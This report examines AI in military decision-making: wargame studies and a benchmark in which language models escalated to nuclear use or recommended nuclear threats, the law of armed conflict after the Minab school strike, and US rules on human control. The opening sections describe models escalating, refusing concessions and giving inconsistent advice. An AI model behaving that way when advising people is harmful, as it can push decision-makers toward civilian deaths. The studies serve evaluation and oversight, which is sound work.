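The simulation also had a small probability of accidentally replacing a model's action with a more violent one, and only that model was informed that the change was unintended. Such accidents happened at least once in 86 per cent of games.

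| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the level of tactical nuclear use or above | 86% of games | 79% | 64% |
| Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14%, both times by accident |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

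Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for use against forces on or near the battlefield, while strategic ones threaten an enemy's homeland. At least one side escalated to tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games. Gemini was the only model to deliberately choose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once.

The 95 per cent figure may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons. Payne's ladder places a threat of strategic attack above the use of tactical nuclear weapons, so a model that went straight from conventional fighting to such a threat would count as having passed the tactical level even if it had used no nuclear weapons. In one scenario, for example, the highest steps GPT-5.2 took were a strategic threat and a final warning. Still, the models' written reasoning makes clear that they were often willing to use tactical nuclear weapons, and that they discussed doing so mainly as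 a way to win.

Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in the tournament. When models de-escalated, they used less violence without offering the other side anything. The mildest option any model chose was "Return to Start Line", which made up about 7 per cent of all actions. Payne does not count it as a concession.

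Nuclear threats didn't work well either. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level moves. Military staff who took these games as a guide would conclude that threatening a nuclear attack usually makes an opponent more dangerous.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most between scenarios. In games without a deadline, it rarely went as far as tactical nuclear use and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it reached that level every time and won six of eight. In one of these, it showed restraint for 18 turns. On the 19th, with defeat close, it ordered tactical nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The simulation's accident rule then turned those strikes into all-out nuclear war.

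The deadline was a turn after which the losing side could not recover. The model had just as much time to think, so this result is not evidence about hurried decisions. The games suggest that a model may become much more forceful when its instructions imply that waiting means defeat, which leaders often believe in a crisis. This conclusion is tentative because there were few games, and because Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios and can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story.

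### Asking eight models for a recommendation

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a model could still influence those decisions by recommending options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) tested what current models recommend. The researchers work at CSIS and at Scale AI, which sells planning software to the Pentagon.

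Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The other 75 covered arms control, countries deciding whether to build nuclear weapons, and attempts to stop them. They varied which real country was making the decision and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

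In an escalation scenario, each model had to recommend one of five courses: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force or using nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were far more common. Recommendations to threaten or use nuclear force together ranged from 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

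The models often contradicted themselves. When a model was asked the same question five times, with only the order of the options changed, it gave the same answer every time in 43 per cent of escalation cases. In 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did so in 42 per cent.

Suppose five officers at a headquarters each ask a model once about the same crisis, and the model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five. There is a 67 per cent chance that at least one of them gets that recommendation (1 − 0.8⁵). Whether the commander hears it may then depend on which officer speaks at the briefing. An officer who asks only once can't know whether the answer is the model's usual one.

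Consistency wouldn't make the advice safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on escalation. It recommended not escalating in 58 per cent of its answers, more than any other model, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 per cent.

Models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, although the scenarios were otherwise identical. Some of this difference may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear policies. Pakistan, for instance, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. But if military staff use a model to play North Korea in a wargame, and the model is too quick to make nuclear threats, they may come to expect an attack that North Korea isn't planning.

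Wording had a smaller effect. Adding that the country's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response raised the share of nuclear options by about eight percentage points for DeepSeek and four each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. An aide who describes a crisis in frightened terms to one of the three affected models may get more forceful advice than a calm colleague would.

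The models' advice was more hawkish on some questions than on others. Almost all their answers on whether a country should build nuclear weapons were no, but GLM's and Gemini's answers on arms control rejected cooperation about 70 per cent of the time. An armed force that tested a model only on crisis escalation could therefore be surprised by its advice on a treaty.

### Why the two studies look so different

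Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 64 per cent of Payne's games, but recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers to the benchmark's escalation questions.

Part of the gap arises because one figure is a share of games and the other is a share of single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model had a 2 per cent chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn, independently of earlier turns, it would do so at least once in 28 per cent of 16-turn games (1 − 0.98¹⁶). That still leaves a large difference to explain.

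Payne's instructions probably account for some of this behaviour. Every game had a winner, and a model that gave up territory came closer to losing. In some scenarios, Payne told the attacking side that its opportunity might not come again, and models quoted this to justify escalation. The prompts also described one country's leader as unpredictable. Gemini wrote a good deal about using its unpredictable reputation as a weapon. Payne treats this as part of the model's strategic personality, but some of it came from the prompts.

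The models' refusal to make concessions should be interpreted with the same caution. Kennedy ended the Cuban crisis partly by secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey. He gave up little by doing so, and it offered the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a way out. A model playing to win might not look for that kind of bargain. But Payne's menu of options did include small concessions, and real leaders also believe that giving way will make them look weak. One tournament can't show whether models undervalue compromise, but the result is a good reason to test it.

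The benchmark had the opposite problem, because it offered too few options. A model could not recommend consulting allies, sending a private message or asking for more information. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a small sample of questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Most of the alternatives the models suggested were close to an option already on the list, often with conditions attached. The lack of options therefore probably did not create the results, though it may have distorted them somewhat.

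Neither study gave people the same task. The rate of nuclear use in Payne's games is far above the historical rate, which has been zero since 1945, but human players might also do things in a game that they would never do in office, because no real cities are at stake. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. That is plausible, and it would matter for real advice as well as for games, but a fair test would need people to play under the same rules.

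OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also released newer models since these experiments, and a military version may come with its own instructions, documents and tools. Jensen and colleagues say that their findings apply only to the versions they tested and that any system in use needs its own evaluation. The exact percentages will go out of date quickly, so they are a worse guide to what a buyer should test than the finding that answers change with the country, the wording or a second attempt.

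### From playing a leader to advising one

A model that advises a president, unlike one that plays the president in a game, can affect the decision only by persuading someone. In experiments, military personnel have often ignored machine advice, so a recommendation to threaten nuclear war might have no effect. Neither Payne's games nor the benchmark measured whether people would follow a model's advice.

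Even a recommendation that leaders reject can affect their decision. Suppose a model gives the ministers in the strait war three options: wait, mine the channel or threaten a nuclear strike. They dismiss the nuclear threat at once, but mining the channel now looks moderate by comparison. If the options had been to wait, negotiate or mine, mining would have been the most aggressive. Jensen and colleagues have a related worry that tools which readily offer nuclear threats could help make them seem normal.

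Researchers could test this by giving some teams of officers and officials a model to consult during a simulated crisis, giving other teams only human advisers, and comparing their decisions. Some of the models could have a known tendency to favour force. If the teams using those models escalated no more than the others, the results about models as leaders would be much less alarming. If they escalated more, even after rejecting much of the advice, keeping a person in charge would offer less protection than it seems to.

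### How AI could calm a crisis

The same technology could prevent false alarms. Petrov had little more to judge the satellite warning by than his knowledge of the system and the fact that ground radar had detected no missiles. Modern software could compare the supposed launches with the position of the sun, the cloud cover and data from other satellites, and report within seconds that reflected light was a likely cause. In the case of the Chinese ship, it could have compared the manifest with port records and manufacturers' catalogues and listed harmless explanations for each item.

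As with overlapping sensors, such a check would help only if it was independent, so staff couldn't start from the chatbot's label. They would also need to run it before the aircraft took off, when the decision was still easy to change.

AI could also suggest more options between doing nothing and using force. In the case of the ship, a commander could have asked a model for every way to find out what was on board without boarding it. These might have included following the ship, asking China for an explanation or arranging an inspection at the next port, as eventually happened with the *Yinhe*. Kennedy's advisers took days to settle on a blockade. A model could have suggested one within a minute, leaving them those days to debate it.

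Payne's results give this hope some support. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in a dispute over an alliance, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. But one side slowly lost territory throughout, and GPT-5.2's restraint failed against the other models, which learned that they could safely escalate. A government might welcome a cautious adviser during a misunderstanding, but much less so while an enemy was taking its territory.

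Better prediction can still give false reassurance. In one of Payne's games, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might conceal a real strategic strike. It still predicted that GPT-5.2 would only make a threat, and all-out nuclear war followed on that turn. A warning tool could similarly be right for months in predicting that an opponent will back down, then be wrong the first time the opponent doesn't.

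There is no well-documented public case of AI advice stopping a dangerous false alarm, which may be partly because a success would attract little attention. If software had correctly identified the Chinese ship's cargo in the first hour, no aircraft would have taken off, and CNN would probably never have heard about the incident.

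## Who is responsible when a commander acts on machine advice?

A commander who orders a strike on a program's advice has the same legal duties as one who relies on a staff officer. No court can punish a program, so responsibility stays with people and with the state they serve, but it can be hard to say which people. For example, the analyst who recognised the school in Minab as a school took no part in the attack on it, and there is no public evidence that anyone who planned the attack knew the building was a school.

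### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives. A building is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. A naval base that became a school ten years ago fails this test, even if a database still lists it as a base. When in doubt about a building normally used for civilian purposes, attackers must presume that it is civilian.

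The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack on a military target if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The law doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other, so if sinking an ammunition ship would probably kill nine people on a passing ferry, somebody has to decide whether nine deaths are excessive.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, also requires attackers to take feasible precautions. It applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so it covers staff as well as commanders. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. They must also take "constant care" to spare civilians, a duty that Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*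 (2026) applies to all of planning, not just the moment of approval. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so an air-defence crew with one minute to react can check much less than a staff with weeks to study a building.

The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol. They must still take precautions under customary law, which binds all states because states generally follow its rules and accept them as law. According to *The Iranian School Strike* (Rona, 2026), the United States doesn't dispute this.

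States disagree about how much the duty to take precautions requires. *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (Kumar, 2026) reports that countries including Australia, France and the Netherlands think attackers need accurate intelligence about protected places and civilian life before they strike. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual calls for good-faith decisions based on the information people have at the time, and treats precaution as a matter of due diligence.

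### What counts as available information?

Courts are supposed to judge commanders without hindsight. In 1944, the German general Lothar Rendulic ordered his troops to devastate northern Norway because he expected Soviet forces to pursue him, but the pursuit never came. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge in 1948, finding that he could honestly have thought the destruction necessary, given how things looked to him then.

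This principle protects honest mistakes, but it doesn't excuse a commander who avoids finding out the facts. In its 2003 judgment on the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected when "making reasonable use of the information available". A commander who ignores a report can fail that test even if they sincerely believe the target is military.

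The 2019 note about the Minab school was in a tool that was not connected to the main database. An officer could have read the whole target file without finding it, so it was probably not available to the person who approved the strike. But it was available to the US military as an institution, because a senior commander could have ordered staff to search such tools, or to connect them, months before the war. Kumar cites commentators who argue that the duty to gather information can extend to the top of the chain of command for this reason.

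A confidence score is usually easier to find. Suppose an officer's screen lists a "supply ship", and opening the entry would show a score of 0.55. Reasonable use of the information surely includes opening the entry if the officer has ten minutes to decide, but it might not if a missile is incoming.

If the score is misleading, the officer can't tell from the screen. The people who approved the software could have tested it, so they are more to blame than an officer who believed the score.

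Some lawyers would extend the duty to take feasible precautions to the software's settings. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) argues that planners can choose which datasets a targeting platform uses and have it flag old data. If a bad setup led them to feed it outdated data, that would itself breach the duty. This reading fits the words "those who plan", but it depends on what the platform could do, which public accounts of Maven leave unclear.

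### Was the strike on Minab a war crime?

In September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. That standard is lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal court requires. The finding is not binding, and the mission can't bring criminal cases, as CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes.

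According to NHPR's *U.N.-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran* (2026), the mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out an errant missile. The mission said that failing to update the record and verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". In its view, the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. Common Dreams' *UN Experts Say US War Crimes Likely in Iran School, Sports Complex* adds that the mission cited public statements in which President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth played down civilian protection.

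The US government did not answer the mission's requests for information. The White House and the State Department then rejected the report, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Trump had said in June that "nobody" attacked the school on purpose. If true, that would rebut a charge of deliberately attacking children, but not one of recklessness.

Some critics of the finding also criticize the war. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects the mission's reasoning, but it calls the attack on Iran an act of aggression and says American forces undoubtedly committed war crimes during it. Rona's *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026) says the mission could have done more to make a convincing case.

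The word "indiscriminate" is one difficulty. Rona wrote in March that lawyers normally use this charge when attackers don't care what they hit, whereas the missiles at Minab hit the building that planners had chosen. The mission's description of the intelligence is also unclear. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* quotes the mission as saying that the United States had intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site, while Bloomberg describes an old label on a building. These would be different mistakes, and planners would have needed different checks to catch them.

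There is much more agreement that the United States failed to take feasible precautions. Rona thinks it "almost certainly" did, and Just Security finds it hard to reconcile using old data with a duty to do everything feasible, because the building was fixed and unclassified images showed its conversion. On distinction, Just Security considers the attack a violation on its face because the target was in fact a school, but Rona doubts that it was one if the planners honestly believed the building was part of the base.

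Just Security also asks whether anyone checked the result of the first missile before the others hit. If the military programmed all the strikes in advance, perhaps nobody could have called off the rest. The plan itself would then be open to question under Article 57, since planners could have left time for another look.

Failing to take precautions is unlawful, but it isn't automatically a war crime. Rona, who helped draft the detailed definitions of crimes for the International Criminal Court (ICC), says its founders deliberately left this failure off the list because they thought the standard was too vague for a criminal charge. Trumbull (2026) argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that this body of law is ill suited to giving the public quick answers after an attack kills civilians. That is fair, because the answers depend on what particular people knew. At Minab, however,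 the main obstacle now is that the Pentagon has kept its findings secret.

### What a prosecutor would have to prove

The mission could make a finding about the United States as a whole, but a criminal court would have to decide what one named person did and knew. The table sets out the main possible charges.

| Possible charge | What a prosecutor would have to prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
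| Intentionally attacking a civilian object, under the ICC's statute | The accused meant to hit the building and knew it was civilian | Planners apparently thought it was a naval base |
| Launching an indiscriminate attack, under customary law | The accused knowingly took an unjustified risk of hitting civilians | Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough |
| A breach of the US War Crimes Act, on Rona's reading | The accused failed to take all necessary steps to spare a protected building, and people died | The 1907 rule behind this charge does not mention schools |
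| Dereliction of duty, under US military law | The accused knew or should have known of a duty and neglected it | Applies only to people in uniform |

The ICC has no jurisdiction because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction by a special declaration, but that could expose Iranian officials to prosecution. Rona sees no prospect of an American criminal investigation under Trump. He argues that a later administration could still open one, because US law sets no time limit for war crimes that cause death.

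Responsibility depends heavily on whether a reckless attack counts as a wilful one. Kumar, who works for Human Rights Watch, cites judgments of the Yugoslavia tribunal that treat a reckless attack on civilians as wilful, but US military lawyers generally take "wilfully" to mean deliberately. The Asser Institute adds that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent or recklessness, even though the failure is not itself a war crime. Planners who trusted a bad label may have been careless without ever thinking about the risk, so the institute goes too far in suggesting that they could hardly deny intending an unlawful attack or consciously accepting the risk of one.

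The best public evidence that senior commanders were aware of the risk is CNN's report that they set aside general alerts about old intelligence. Suppose they approved 200 fixed targets with old records, and each had a 1 per cent chance of having become civilian. The risk for any one target might not seem substantial, but the chance that at least one of the 200 was civilian would be about 87 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). A commander could therefore say truthfully that there was no particular reason to doubt the school's entry, while knowing that the list was very likely to contain a terrible mistake. Kumar describes work by Azmat Khan and Oona Hathaway that similarly argues that such "mistakes" often come from predictable failures in the system. Prosecutors would still have to persuade a court to judge the whole list rather than a single entry.

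Dereliction of duty is the most realistic charge, according to Just Security, because it doesn't require proof that anyone meant to hit a civilian object. It could also be unfair, because a sergeant who failed to update a record might face a court-martial, while the charge could not apply to a civilian official who had demanded the schedule.

### When many people contribute

Many critics of military AI worry that responsibility will spread among analysts, commanders, developers and data owners until nobody answers for a strike. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Rona thinks it makes mistakes more likely, because people take less care when they don't expect to answer for the result. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that sharing decisions with machines could erode people's sense of moral agency.

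Responsibility can be hard to assign even when the advice comes from people. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence staff misidentified the building. A committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor concluded that the aircrew were not responsible, because others had given them the wrong target. It also thought senior leaders should not be held criminally responsible, because another agency had given them the wrong information. The CIA later dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others.

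Responsibility for Minab becomes clearer when we look at who knew, who could have checked and who set the pace. The table is based on public accounts, which the Pentagon's unreleased findings might change.

| People | What they knew | What they could have checked | Influence on the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst who wrote the 2019 note | The building had changed | Had already checked | None |
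| Targeting staff and lawyers | The military label | Newer images and public listings | Little |
| Senior commanders | Reportedly, that some intelligence needed rechecking | Could have ordered a review or dropped old targets | A great deal |
| Political leaders | Not publicly known | Could have asked how old the intelligence was | The most, because they demanded the opening strike |
| Palantir | Not publicly known | Could have offered earlier the checks it added after the strike | Indirect, through faster software |

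As the first row shows, a criminal case is difficult because a court can't convict someone by combining one person's knowledge with another person's decision. International law can do this for a state, which answers for the conduct of its armed forces and agencies together. Rona lists compensation among the remedies international bodies can order, although he thinks the United States is unlikely to face such a ruling.

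The table doesn't support the view that nobody is morally responsible. If CNN's account is right, senior commanders had a warning and the power to act on it. Political leaders may have known less about the records, but they chose the scale and timing of the attack. An analyst's mistake doesn't reduce their responsibility, because several people can each be seriously to blame for the same deaths.

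However, AI can make the facts harder to establish. The Asser Institute points out that investigators may not be able to trace why a system recommended a target. A staff officer can at least explain a recommendation under questioning, though the explanation may be self-serving.

### The officer at the end of the chain

The opposite worry is that one person will get too much of the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

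An officer who approved the Minab strike might have had a good defence. The officer might have had 12 minutes to decide, the approval of several earlier reviewers, and a file that labelled the building a naval facility and did not mention a school. Punishing an officer in that position would do little to prevent a similar strike, because the next officer would see the same label. Rona expects the legal risk to fall higher up, on people who made policies that they knew or should have known would lead to unlawful deaths. In Rona's view, someone who merely launches a missile is criminally liable only if he or she knew the orders were unlawful or the orders were obviously unlawful.

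The officer's defence is weaker if there was a warning. An officer who saw a score of 0.55 and clicked "accept" could have done more, and so could one who knew that the review was a formality and never told a superior. Lack of time excuses an officer only if somebody else imposed it, so it does not excuse one who had an hour and used 20 seconds of it.

The usual reply to both worries is that armed forces resolved them long ago. Commanders have always relied on staff they could not fully supervise and on intelligence that might be wrong. Under military doctrine, they can delegate tasks but remain responsible for the outcome. On this view, a computer's recommendation is another form of staff work.

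An army can remove a commander whose unit bombed a school without proving that the commander meant to do it. Criminal law is narrower. Under the ICC's statute, a military commander is criminally responsible for subordinates' crimes if he or she knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Just Security uses a stricter test, under which the commander must have known or consciously disregarded clear information, but the statute reserves that test for civilian superiors. Both tests require that a subordinate committed a crime, so this kind of command responsibility doesn't apply if every subordinate made an honest mistake.

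The comparison with a human staff also assumes that the commander can judge the adviser. A general can choose, train and dismiss an intelligence officer, but a captain who must use a platform the Pentagon bought can do none of this and may not have seen its test results. Responsibility for relying on the software should therefore fall mainly on those who chose it, tested it and decided how much time people would have to question it.

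### Should a commander defer to a more accurate system?

If a system identifies targets better than people do, an officer who overrules it may kill civilians by mistake. *The Irresponsibility of Not Using AI in the Military* (2023), which Nadibaidze and colleagues cite, argues that the ethical debate should count the benefits of decision support along with the dangers. The law provides some support for this view. If attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, and a reliable program can check it in seconds, not using the program could be a failure to take precautions.

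Suppose officers mislabel 80 of 1,000 vehicles in realistic tests and the software mislabels 30. An officer who has no information that the software lacks should normally accept its label. Overruling it on instinct would be hard to defend to the family of someone who died as a result.

But software that makes fewer errors overall can still make more of the errors that matter most. Of the software's 30 mistakes, 25 might be civilian vehicles labelled as military. Of the officers' 80 mistakes, only 10 might be of that kind, and the other 70 might be military vehicles they let go. Deferring to the software would then put more than twice as many civilian vehicles on the target list as relying on the officers would. Rona fears this kind of bias because the armed forces choose the training data and face few of the outside pressures that push carmakers to make self-driving cars safe.

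Software may estimate better than any officer how many people a strike would kill. If it estimates that sinking an ammunition ship would kill nine people on a ferry, the officer should take that seriously, but the estimate doesn't settle whether the strike is proportionate, which depends on whether sinking the ship is worth nine lives. Nobody can test a program's accuracy on that question, because there are no agreed right answers to compare it with. A program trained on past approvals would learn only what earlier commanders had accepted.

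Somebody has to choose the standard that the software applies. A supporter of the software could argue that it would apply the same standard every time, whereas one officer might accept nine civilian deaths and another only three. Consistency has some value, but a program could perfectly apply the limits on civilian deaths that Israeli commanders reportedly set in Gaza without making those limits lawful or right.

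Values also affect factual judgements. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), by the legal researcher Anna Rosalie Greipl, describes a system that looks for threats in the way people move. If its developers trained it on people without disabilities, it may flag a civilian as a threat for walking differently or using a mobility aid. An officer who shares the developers' idea of normal movement is unlikely to notice the mistake. A duty to defer is therefore most convincing for narrow factual questions where independent testers have counted each kind of error separately.

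### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a formal role in promoting humanitarian law, accepts decision-support systems provided that they assist human decision-makers and do not replace them, a position it set out in a 2019 paper on AI in armed conflict. It also holds that legal duties belong to people, who can't transfer them to a machine. In 2021 the ICRC called for bans on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, but the call did not cover software that only gives advice.

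Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) similarly opposes targeting decisions that rest solely on automated or AI-generated recommendations. Because of the word "solely", even the 20-second checks that Israeli officers described might meet this standard.

A stricter reading of the ICRC's position would require that the officer could realistically have reached a different answer, with enough time, access to the evidence behind the recommendation and the authority to refuse. Greipl thinks even these safeguards are unlikely to be enough, because people build assumptions into a system long before an officer uses it. She argues that human control must cover the system's whole life, starting with the decision to buy it. On that view, an official who chose a tool without asking how it treats people who walk with a stick would share responsibility for whom it flagged years later.

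## What do governments now require of human control?

Governments' firmest rules on human control are for autonomous weapons. These rules mostly exclude software that recommends a target and waits for a person to approve it, and the international agreements that do cover such software are voluntary. The US Congress has begun to put some duties into law, but the Pentagon has told its staff to adopt AI faster and has blacklisted a supplier that insisted on limits.

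### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The current text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions "in weapon systems". Designers must build these weapons so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

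The directive does not define "appropriate". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who reads the phrase as requiring broad human involvement rather than manual control. A person must assess the surroundings and decide to use the weapon, which can then operate by itself. Senior officials normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before its first use, but the deputy defense secretary can waive these reviews for an urgent military need. The revised directive prohibits no particular weapon, according to a description that Breaking Defense quoted when the directive came out.

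In the war over the strait, a missile that selected its own target would need those reviews, but a program that put the same ship at the top of an officer's target list would not, even if the officer approved the strike after 20 seconds and the same missile sank the ship.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that this gap rests on the false assumption that software preserves human judgement as long as it only shapes a decision. They want the Pentagon to extend the directive to software that generates targets or recommends lethal force. The Pentagon would then have to name one accountable person for each engagement, keep readable records of how the software reached its output, and have lawyers review the software as they would a weapon. People would also have to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting cycle.

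That last requirement would take a lot of staff time. Ten minutes per target at each of five stages comes to about 833 hours for 1,000 targets, or about 70 people working a 12-hour day. A commander who wanted to strike 1,000 targets on the first day of a war would have to find those people or strike fewer targets, and supporters of the rule might consider that constraint its main benefit.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a different extension, which would count software as an autonomous weapon if it could select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive would then cover a future version of Maven that ordered strikes by itself, but not the present one, because a person approves each target. Only Rosen and Anderson-Samways's proposal would apply to the kind of review that failed at Minab.

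In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June 2026 to update the directive. The deadline fell in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The memorandum does not tell the Pentagon to extend the directive to advisory software, but it does require all AI in national security work to be "controllable". It defines this as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A headquarters could meet that definition with software it can switch off at any time, even if nobody there ever questions the target lists the software produces.

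The memorandum also cancelled President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance. The old guidance had barred agencies from taking people out of actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. The word "informing" meant the ban could cover a warning system or a tool that drafts options. Trump ordered a replacement policy and a classified annex, so some of the current rules may be secret.

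### The push for speed

In an AI strategy memo on 9 January 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for an "AI-first" fighting force. Basumallik and colleagues quote him as writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well an AI system does what its users intend. Hegseth also told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services.

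Delay can lead to deaths, for example if an enemy's software found American ships first. But how much risk of error to accept for the sake of speed depends on the task, because a transport office that starts using a flawed summarising tool can correct the summaries, while a targeting staff can't undo a strike on a school.

The Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI, set out in a 2021 memo, do cover decision support. They include testing and monitoring. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on how closely developers follow them. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the auditors surveyed officials on 10 of more than 300 projects, including tools for identifying targets and improving tactical decisions. Four officials said their project's requirements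 did not align with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use.

Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The staffing shortage is more worrying. The division that helps teach the tenets had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but had filled only three posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are only a memo, not a formal department instruction.

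### What Congress has put into law

Unlike the directive, the annual defence act for 2026 covers advisory software. It requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027 and use it on all its major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as major if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, so Maven, with more than 100,000 users, qualifies.

Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems might have fewer than 500 users. A planning tool for a handful of nuclear staff officers could therefore be exempt from the assessments Congress requires. Congress also set no minimum level of performance. The assessments cover the model but not the officers who use it, so a model could do well even if its users approved targets without looking at the evidence.

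Another clause requires the Pentagon to notify Congress in writing within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09 and to give its reasons. This helps lawmakers track exceptions for weapons, but the Pentagon needs no waiver for software that the directive doesn't cover.

At a hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

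The Senate Armed Services Committee had already approved stronger wording in its draft defence bill for 2027. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and spell out some of what that phrase requires. Operators would need to be able to supervise and stop a system. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its selection of targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses.

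These records could be very useful for decision support. After a strike like the one on Minab, investigators could see which database entry put the building on the list. A near-miss report might have warned other commands about the chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo. The definitions in the final law would determine whether the clauses cover a program that only ranks targets. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that systems work against enemies who adapt, although the administration has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

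The draft also bans using AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not ban AI from nuclear targeting, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. Under the draft, a president could therefore still choose from a list of nuclear targets that AI had drawn up.

None of this is law yet. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the House passed its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, but the Senate failed to open debate on its own. In mid-November, committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not pass one by 3 January 2027, both bills expire. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, and Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill behind these clauses, is in line to chair the Senate committee, so the clauses may return even if the current bills expire.

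### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's demand for access to Claude for "all lawful purposes" led to a dispute with Anthropic, the model's developer. In talks that collapsed early in 2026, Anthropic insisted on exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon held that the law and the chain of command, not a contractor, should set the limits.

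On 3 March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
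| Ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Position in late November | Permanently blocked | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

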